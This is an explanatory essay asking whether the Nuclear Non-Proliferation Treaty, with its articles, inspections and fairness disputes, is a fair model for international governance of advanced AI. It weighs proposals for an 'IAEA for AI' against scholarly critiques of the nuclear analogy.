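# Whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a fair model for governing advanced AI

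## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty say, and who wants to copy it for AI?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their weapons, while every other member renounces them and accepts inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Diplomats call this exchange the bargain.

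Since 2023, AI executives, UN officials and scholars have proposed governing advanced AI with institutions modelled on the nuclear ones. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems and any more powerful successors. The usual slogan is "an IAEA for AI". Most of these proposals are about safety. Their fairness, especially to countries that do not build advanced AI themselves, is a separate question that depends a good deal on which part of the nuclear system a proposal copies.

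### The treaty's articles

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so. Because the date is fixed, a country that tested its first bomb later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its nuclear weapons.

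In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Neither article limits what the five may build for themselves.

Inspection is also one-sided, because the treaty requires it only of non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article III, each of them must conclude an agreement with the IAEA on safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agreement must cover all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. Article III also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce the kinds usable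 in weapons, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. Inspectors are supposed to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

The promises made in return are in Articles IV and VI. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they respect Articles I and II. All parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those "in a position to do so" must help develop peaceful uses further, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. The article sets no sums or deadlines and creates no fund. Article V made a more specific promise, to give non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research and development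 costs. Engineers then hoped to dig canals and harbours with these explosions, but the promised service never came into being.

Under Article VI every party, with or without nuclear weapons, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty of general and complete disarmament. As written, the article requires parties to negotiate, but it sets no deadline for disarmament and assigns no inspector to measure progress. States have argued for decades over whether the five nuclear-weapon states have honoured Article VI and whether nuclear exporters have honoured Article IV.

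Amending the treaty is very hard. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so any one of the five can block a change. Leaving is easier, at least on paper. Under Article X, a state can withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests and gives three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

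Article X also required a conference, twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, to decide by majority whether to keep it in force indefinitely or extend it for a fixed period or periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose indefinite extension. The parties still hold conferences to review the treaty's operation, but the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the chance to make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

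### Treaty, agency and export controls

People who propose "a nuclear model" for AI often run together three things that came into being separately and could exist separately.

The treaty is a set of promises between states, while the IAEA is an organisation more than a decade older than the treaty. It grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative of 1953 and was inspecting nuclear facilities under individual agreements before the NPT existed. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT, but all three belong to the IAEA. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, lists the agency's purposes as promoting peaceful nuclear energy, preventing proliferation and verifying compliance with the treaty. People in the AI debate usually use "IAEA" to mean just inspectors, which makes the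 agency's promotion of nuclear energy easy to forget.

Supplier states set nuclear export controls. The treaty's rule for sellers doesn't define what counts as specially designed equipment, and the exporting countries settled that largely among themselves. The best-known forum is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its members agree on guidelines for what they will sell and on what conditions, and countries that only buy have no vote. Export controls can therefore affect a state that never consented to them, as can the limits the United States has placed on sales of advanced AI chips.

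*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rightly treats the agency and the treaty as separate proposals. A non-proliferation treaty for AI would probably have to divide the world into permitted and forbidden builders, but an inspectorate for AI would not need to.

### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

People were already comparing AI to nuclear technology before 2023. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which rejects the analogy, traces it to a 2019 remark by Bill Gates and to researchers who had looked to the IAEA or Atoms for Peace as models. But later proposals keep returning to the version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's leaders. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable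 than even AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work.

They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train and run models). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed a system, and set how securely the developer had to guard it. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains the same hope more fully, arguing that the largest models depend on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure that a regulator can find.

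Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The agency would focus on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits.

The post also called for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments might set up a joint project, or everyone might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

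The 2023 plan borrows inspectors from the nuclear system and something like its accounting of nuclear material, with compute in place of uranium and plutonium. Under the NPT, the states without nuclear weapons must accept inspectors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would send them to whoever was furthest ahead, presumably including OpenAI. Their scheme is more even-handed than the treaty in that respect. Their agency would also be stronger, since Article III limits safeguards to verification, and an inspector who finds a violation cannot shut down a reactor.

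The yearly limit on growth has no counterpart in the NPT, which doesn't cap the size of any country's arsenal. The limit is closer to the agreements of the 1970s in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers. A limit that applied only at the frontier might even help those behind catch up.

The 2023 plan lacks most of what makes the NPT a bargain. Nobody renounces anything under it, and it has no equivalent of Article IV's right to the technology or Article VI's duty to negotiate away the leaders' advantage. It also has no rule for suppliers, voting procedure or right to withdraw. The post does say that people around the world should decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, but it admits that the way to design a mechanism for this was not yet known. It also argues against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would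 take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. The plan would therefore supervise continued development, while the core of the NPT is a commitment by most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Later supporters

In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Later that year Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the world might one day need an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems, but the idea most closely linked with him is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and share. By July 2026 Hassabis had a more modest plan. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), he proposed a standards body like the one that oversees American securities brokers, to which companies would at first submit models voluntarily,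 up to 30 days before release.

Outside the industry, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international agency against chemical weapons, cite governments' past management of global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as a reason to govern AI too (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue for constraints on AI development that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The IAEA does this kind of work, but so do many other regimes, so these features alone don't show that a proposal is based on the nuclear model.

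If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed by campaigners against superintelligence, draws more plainly on the NPT itself. The preamble cites the precedent of "prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements", and one of its clauses, on cooperating to verify AI activities, closely follows the wording of the NPT's own preamble. Its purpose differs from the NPT's in that it seeks to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence under present conditions, rather than to limit the number of countries that have it.

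OpenAI's position has shifted. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, it asked for "freedom of intelligence", meaning a freedom to use and benefit from AGI, protected from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws". Eleven months later, at a summit in New Delhi, Altman again said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). NDTV quoted him warning in the same speech that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". Brookings (2026) concluded from the summit that the United States might support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global structures for governing AI.

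In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. That month OpenAI also published a framework for US federal law that gives a model's evaluator no power to block its deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this with the framework of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

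In September, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a plan for international standards under American leadership. OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would decide whether to adopt them. OpenAI named aviation and financial stability as models, fields in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Two days later, Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and said these should not lock in incumbents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

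The idea of an IAEA for AI resurfaced in October, when Altman privately described to OpenAI employees three ways the race for superintelligence might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was an IAEA-style regulator, and another was a merger of the main laboratories or a single consortium supplying its models to the participating nations. In the third, one company would gain enough power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", depriving its rivals of the chips they need. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman preferred the regulator and called the single-company outcome "terrible", but also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. According to Huxiu, he wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which course to promote.

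OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) revived the 2023 idea of a cap on capability. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that a developer prove it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Across these two years, the international authority with power to slow or stop a developer appears in speeches, a blog post and a staff meeting, but not in the detailed proposals that OpenAI has addressed to Washington.

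### Four tests of fairness

Someone who calls an arrangement like this unfair may have any of four complaints in mind, and one can be valid against a treaty even if another isn't.

The complaint may be that the states bound by the treaty had no say in it. When the UN General Assembly voted on the NPT in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and 21 states abstained, among them India, Brazil, Argentina and France, according to the voting list that the IAEA printed with the text. No state had to join, but those that did accepted an amendment rule that favours the five nuclear-weapon states, and a country with little power may sign because staying out would hurt it more. For AI, whether this complaint applies depends on who sets the threshold, and in particular on whether countries without a leading laboratory take part.

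Fairness may instead concern how the treaty distributes burdens and benefits. The non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspections and forgo nuclear weapons, but each is also safer if its neighbours don't have them. An unequal treaty can leave its weaker members better off than no treaty would, so it should be compared with what would otherwise have happened as well as with an equal division.

Some of the NPT's promises are easier to check than others. The IAEA can measure a non-nuclear-weapon state's plutonium, but it is much harder to show that a government has failed to negotiate in good faith or has shared less technology than was "possible". A pledge to share the benefits of AI would be just as hard to enforce if its drafters named no quantities or dates.

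Finally, the rules may apply unequally. The inequality can be explicit, as when Article IX puts states in different classes, or it can arise in practice, when everyone has the same duties but only some face consequences for ignoring them. An AI threshold that exempted every system built before a certain date would explicitly favor the leading companies, as the 1967 date favored the five nuclear powers. OpenAI's 2023 plan contains no such exemption, though it also gives no figure for the threshold.

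## Has the treaty been fair to the countries that gave up nuclear weapons?

The NPT has probably left most non-nuclear-weapon states safer than they would have been without it. The five nuclear-weapon states together hold far fewer warheads than they did in the 1980s, but none has a plan to disarm completely, and they are still modernising their arsenals. People who disagree about the treaty's fairness often accept both that it has made these states safer and that disarmament is incomplete, but weigh the two differently.

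In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Nina Tannenwald (2013) sorts complaints about the treaty's fairness into two kinds. Procedural complaints are about inspection and enforcement, which fall much more heavily on unarmed states. Distributive complaints are about who gets security and technology, and how little the unarmed states receive for what they gave up. She traces both to disappointment among the non-nuclear-weapon states, which believed the treaty would lead to a disarmed world and have come to see it as a way of managing the existing order for the benefit of the armed states. Tannenwald doesn't object to inequality as such, and thinks states can accept it if it has a principled basis and will end some day, however distant.

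Christopher Ford, who later ran non-proliferation policy at the US State Department, thinks the complaint that the treaty is unfair is misconceived. In the Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots*, Ford notes that people often argue about nuclear weapons in moral terms, which they seldom did about earlier weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons* quotes his question about whether the indigenous peoples the Vikings met in Greenland and Newfoundland would have been justified in demanding a share of their iron weapons. But the Vikings had promised those peoples nothing, whereas the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up the option of nuclear weapons in exchange for promises. Ford also suspects that talk of unfairness is a cover for seeking the bomb. Tannenwald answers that governments with no weapons programme regularly make the same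 complaint.

### Who shaped the treaty

The idea for the treaty came from Ireland, a small country without nuclear weapons. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing for a ban on their spread, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. The resolution's terms were close to what Articles I and II of the treaty now require.

The non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, wanted the nuclear powers to give something up as well. Eight of them, including India, Mexico, Egypt and Sweden, sat on the committee in Geneva that negotiated the treaty. In 1965 the General Assembly backed their demand for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear countries.

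The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless wrote the drafts. Their identical texts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed giving disarmament its own article and adding a duty to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers accepted weaker versions of both proposals but would not commit to the specific disarmament measures that several non-aligned states wanted.

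Some of the hardest bargaining over the treaty had little to do with the majority of countries, which had no nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Non-Protestation Treaty*, Watkins's critical history, describes how the talks stalled for four years over American plans for a jointly run Western nuclear force, which would have given West Germany access to the weapons. France, already a nuclear power, complained in a diplomatic note that the draft sanctioned "the supremacy of some countries over the rest" (quoted in Dombey, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). It still joined in 1992, as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

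The non-nuclear-weapon states had their best chance to renegotiate in 1995, when the treaty's first term ran out. Arab governments would not let it become permanent without a resolution urging every state in the Middle East to join, which meant Israel above all, and they got one. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference by 2012 on ridding the region of weapons of mass destruction. The conference did not take place, and in 2013 Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest. Its ambassador, Hisham Badr, said the region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". The non-nuclear-weapon states had more say in the treaty than its harsher critics allow, but after 1995 they had little leverage to enforce what they had won.

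### Security for unarmed states

A country that forgoes nuclear weapons usually wants its neighbours to forgo them too. Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy under President Carter, defended the treaty on this ground in a 1985 article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*. He argued that countries without the bomb could reasonably accept unequal rules, because a world with many more nuclear powers would be more dangerous for them too.

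Nye argues in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) that new nuclear weapons are more likely to go off by accident or in the wrong hands in regions with more civil wars and coups, or weaker civilian control over the armed forces. Crises also become harder to manage as more nuclear-armed states take part. A country close to building its first bomb may be less secure than before it started, a stage Nye calls the "valley of vulnerability". But the political theorist Kenneth Waltz thought the bomb would make regional rivals as cautious as it had made the superpowers. If Waltz was right, the treaty has denied weaker countries a source of safety, and its inequality is much harder to defend.

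A country's decision to give up nuclear weapons helps its neighbours only if they believe it. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, argues in Asterisk that the NPT and the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones solved this problem by letting governments show credibly that they were not building bombs. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the first such zone. Argentina and Brazil, which had long been suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect both.

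In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Only North Korea has acquired them in the past twenty-five years, according to the Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*, the report of an American task force. The treaty is only part of the reason. Robichaud compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, and gives much of the credit to American and Soviet pressure on allies, export controls, sanctions and a growing belief that respectable countries do without the bomb.

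The added safety is also unevenly spread. Japan, South Korea and NATO's non-nuclear members have renounced nuclear weapons but live under American protection, while most of Africa can rely only on the law and other countries' restraint. For decades, states without nuclear weapons have asked for a legally binding promise that nobody will use them against them, and the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes have never given one to all of these states. Countries outside any alliance may still be better off than they would be in a world with thirty nuclear powers, but they have accepted the treaty's limits without the protection that makes those limits easy for Germany or Japan.

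Nye accepts nuclear deterrence only for self-defence, and only if governments try to reduce their reliance on the weapons over time. A nuclear-weapon state that stops trying therefore weakens his argument for its privilege.

### India's complaint and India's exemption

India refused to join the NPT in 1968, tested a nuclear device in 1974 and tested five more in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the 1998 tests a few months later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty more secure, and why deterrence would work in the West but not in India. By his count, only Africa and southern Asia lay outside some nuclear power's protection, a division he called "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". India could have accepted an untested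 nuclear option, he wrote, until the treaty's 1995 extension made the five powers' arsenals permanently legitimate. He wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

Singh's questions expose an inconsistency, since a government that calls its own bomb essential can't easily tell others that theirs would be useless. The questions do less to justify India's tests. Himal's *India Doomsday Clock*, a South Asian rebuttal, points out that relations with China had improved, the threat to India had shrunk, and Indian doctrine had long held nuclear deterrence to be "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* adds that the Indian public wanted international recognition. Pakistan responded with its own tests within three weeks, as Nye's argument about neighbours would predict.

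India then received better treatment than many countries that had joined the treaty. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered it nuclear trade if it separated its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. The United States had refused such trade with countries outside the treaty for about thirty years, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had a rule against it. The group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, but in September 2008 it made an exception for India. This let India buy reactors and fuel abroad while keeping its weapons and building more.

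Indian leaders saw the exemption as the end of a long injustice, and the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported it because it brought more plants under inspection. To countries that had renounced nuclear weapons, it was a sign that a country could benefit from staying out of the treaty. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. It then cited the exemption in blocking talks on a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons. This is perhaps the hardest episode in the treaty's history to defend as fair, because the suppliers gave India much of what other countries had received for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, though India had made no such promise.

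Inspections are also unequal. The IAEA spends money checking on Canada and Germany, which hardly anyone suspects, partly to show that it treats all non-nuclear-weapon states alike. The nuclear-weapon states open only a small fraction of their nuclear plants to inspection, and do so voluntarily. The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, bind every party to the same rules. Tannenwald finds that resentment of this inequality has led many non-nuclear-weapon states that support the NPT to resist stricter inspections, however useful they might be, because they would add to an already unequal burden.

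### What Article IV has delivered

Developing countries receive nuclear help mainly through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. Much of this help is for uses other than electricity, and typical projects use radiation to treat cancer or breed hardier crops. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022) also mentions work on food shortages and public health. Ford, speaking for the US government at an IAEA conference, presented the programme as a benefit of the non-proliferation regime for developing countries (*Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, 2018).

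The programme's budget is small. In the mid-2020s, IAEA members set a target of between €90 million and €100 million a year for its main fund, which covers about 150 countries and territories, so the average is well under €1 million each. Contributions to this fund are voluntary, while the agency pays for safeguards mostly out of compulsory dues, so the inspectors' budget is more secure. The aid is also a poor reward for renouncing weapons because countries can receive it without joining the NPT, as Pakistan does.

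There is also some evidence that the aid has worked against the treaty's purpose. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, compiled data on the agency's projects since 1972 and found that countries that received more help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the processes that turn uranium into fuel and deal with it after use) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This correlation is hard to interpret, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help.

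Other scholars doubt that civilian programmes have been so dangerous. Hymans (2011) argues from the history of Yugoslavia that international cooperation may often have hampered developing countries' capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that reactors have rarely led to bombs largely because governments feared they would and took precautions. On that view, sharing nuclear technology was fairly safe because suppliers attached conditions, which many recipients resent.

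This resentment is strongest over enrichment. The same plants can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and the treaty does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states to build them. Since the 2000s the United States has encouraged newcomers to do without them. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to forgo them permanently, and American officials began to call its agreement the "gold standard". South Korea would not accept similar limits in 2013, pointing out that the United States allowed Japan to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called even an international fuel bank "nuclear apartheid". There are good safety reasons to keep enrichment rare, but the countries that already have plants keep them, so the burden falls on those that come later.

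### What Article VI requires, and what has happened

In July 1996, after a campaign by non-aligned countries, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges held unanimously that states must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. They described this as a duty to achieve a precise result. According to Singh, all the other nuclear-weapon states decried the opinion.

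Ford defended a narrower reading in *Debating Disarmament* (2007). He argued that Article VI uses the word "pursue", not "conclude", that the drafters had rejected proposals to name specific steps, and that no government can conclude a treaty alone. He considered the court's added wording an error in a non-binding opinion, and thought the United States was complying with Article VI.

Ford's reading fits the treaty's text better. But even that reading requires good faith, so a government that turned down every serious offer to negotiate would breach the duty on either the narrow or the broad reading. The parties have also made commitments beyond the text. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and agreed to thirteen practical steps, which the United States and others declined to reaffirm five years later. The Marshall Islands, where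 the United States once tested its bombs, tried to have the court settle the matter in cases against Britain, India and Pakistan. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three cases without ruling on the question, the British one by the president's casting vote.

The five nuclear-weapon states can point to large reductions. Nye estimates that the world had about 50,000 warheads at the Cold War peak and about 13,000 in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists estimates a higher peak, around 70,000 in 1986, and a little over 12,000 at the start of 2025. By either estimate, the total has fallen by about three-quarters or more, and American and Russian cuts account for nearly all of the decline.

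That progress has stalled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* urged Washington to accept. The United States instead asked for talks that would include China, whose arsenal is growing, but China said it was not interested. According to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States had still not engaged constructively with either country on nuclear weapons by September. The Quincy Institute estimates that the American nuclear modernisation programme will cost $1.7 trillion over thirty years. Each of the three governments can blame the other two, but together they are not doing what Article VI requires on either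 reading.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third conference in a row they failed to agree on a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010. The conference decides by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement.

The immediate obstacle at the 2026 review conference was a dispute over Iran. American and Israeli forces had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward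 for adoption.

By then the draft contained much less about disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments, according to Flatoff and Kimball. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the drafters removed or weakened, including criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START and the principle that "indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession". Many non-nuclear-weapon states regard that principle as the condition on which they made the treaty permanent in 1995. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the conference's failure to the Iran war and to the five's unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

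During the drafting, the states without nuclear weapons defeated an American attempt to delete the text's support for the treaty banning nuclear tests. Afterwards Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said it had expected the nuclear-weapon states to be more flexible, given how much flexibility others had shown.

The draft would also have had the parties discuss the nuclear-weapon states' reports on their own conduct face to face at the next conference, in 2031. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process separately. Russia and China objected, and the conference closed without adopting them.

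## Is AI enough like nuclear technology for the comparison to hold?

The NPT's record is a guide to AI only if AI and nuclear technology are alike in the respects that made the treaty work. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and governance, compared the two in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), before most of today's proposals existed. He had a narrower aim than those proposals, asking whether governments could limit the military uses of AI, and drew three lessons from their experience with nuclear weapons.

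Maas draws three lessons from nuclear weapons for military AI. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions. The second is that communities of experts can bring about arms control, as when American and Soviet scientists helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The third is that some failures will happen in any system with complicated, closely linked parts, however careful the operators are. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents". In 1979, for example, American officers saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack on their screens because a training exercise had got into the warning computers. Maas expects many military AI systems to remain prone to such accidents, and so finds assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate.

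Norms and expert communities are reasons to be optimistic about a treaty. But deciding which countries may own the technology may not be enough, because permitted owners also have normal accidents, and these may harm countries that renounced it.

Maas concedes that AI and nuclear technology differ in important ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Maas's 2019 article as saying that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, and that inspectors would find it hard to verify. Maas nevertheless considered the nuclear lessons essential for anyone working on arms control. Critics of the nuclear model who cite Maas as an ally are therefore only partly right, since Maas accepts the comparison with qualifications.

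Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, catalogued 55 analogies for AI, including brains, aliens and electricity. Maas argues that an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose, and that the danger is adopting one without noticing what it leaves out. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons directs officials to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity raises questions of distribution and inequality. Someone who starts from the nuclear comparison will probably ask whom to keep from getting advanced AI before asking who will lack access to it. Metaphors have limited influence, though. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than people who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of both groups favoured them.

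*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models by function. People who invoke the IAEA or the NPT mostly want a body that enforces standards or restrictions. Critics of that model have focused, "whether fairly or not", on the nuclear analogy itself. One of them, Stewart, thinks AI governance could learn more from the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess how ready a country's regulators are for a nuclear programme, than from its safeguards. Others point out how slowly the agency acquired its powers. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took the leading role in non-proliferation with the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. At that pace, the AI systems an inspectorate was set up to inspect would be obsolete long before it had finished negotiating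 its powers.

### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the analogy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the most direct case against the nuclear model in their 2025 article for AI Frontiers. They first argue that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every sector, and most of them, even military ones, are not weapons.

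Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has a line between peaceful and military use that AI lacks. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without ever enriching uranium, and the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly those terms. An AI system that helps chemists design drugs, however, could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero overstate how clear the nuclear line is, because enrichment plants can serve both purposes. But inspectors can at least measure enrichment, which is about 3 to 5 per cent for most reactor fuel and about 90 per cent for weapons material. There is no comparable measure for AI models.

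Horowitz and Kahn next consider excludability, meaning whether those who hold a resource can keep others from getting it. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel". A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere, which in the nuclear case is plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn think this concentration is temporary. Smugglers already move chips, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. Knowledge and trained models, unlike uranium, can also spread by copying.

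Finally, they argue that even a crude, old atomic bomb transforms a country's strategic position, so what matters is mostly whether a country has one. The strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as it does with aircraft or engines. They conclude that governments should look to standards bodies, such as the one for civil aviation, instead of the IAEA.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. That is a large exception, because OpenAI's 2023 post was about superintelligence. Their point about gradual value is therefore a strong argument against an NPT for the AI systems businesses use today, but a much weaker one against an inspectorate for the few most powerful systems. Nuclear capability is also partly a matter of degree. Japan has no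 bomb, but its neighbours know that it has enrichment and reprocessing plants and could probably build one quickly.

### Chips compared with uranium

Horowitz and Kahn make nuclear materials sound scarcer by nature than they are. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but few have the industrial plant to enrich it, which suppliers kept scarce through decades of export controls that sometimes failed. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. So chips don't have to be perfectly controllable to be as controllable as enrichment has been.

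Two works that Hatz reviews defend chip controls on roughly these grounds. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that chips give regulators a means of control that data and algorithms don't, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Baker (2023), who studied how states have verified nuclear arms control, thinks the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be made as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the technical methods and institutions beforehand. Baker's claim is about what could be built, so it doesn't contradict Horowitz and Kahn's description of how porous the controls are now.

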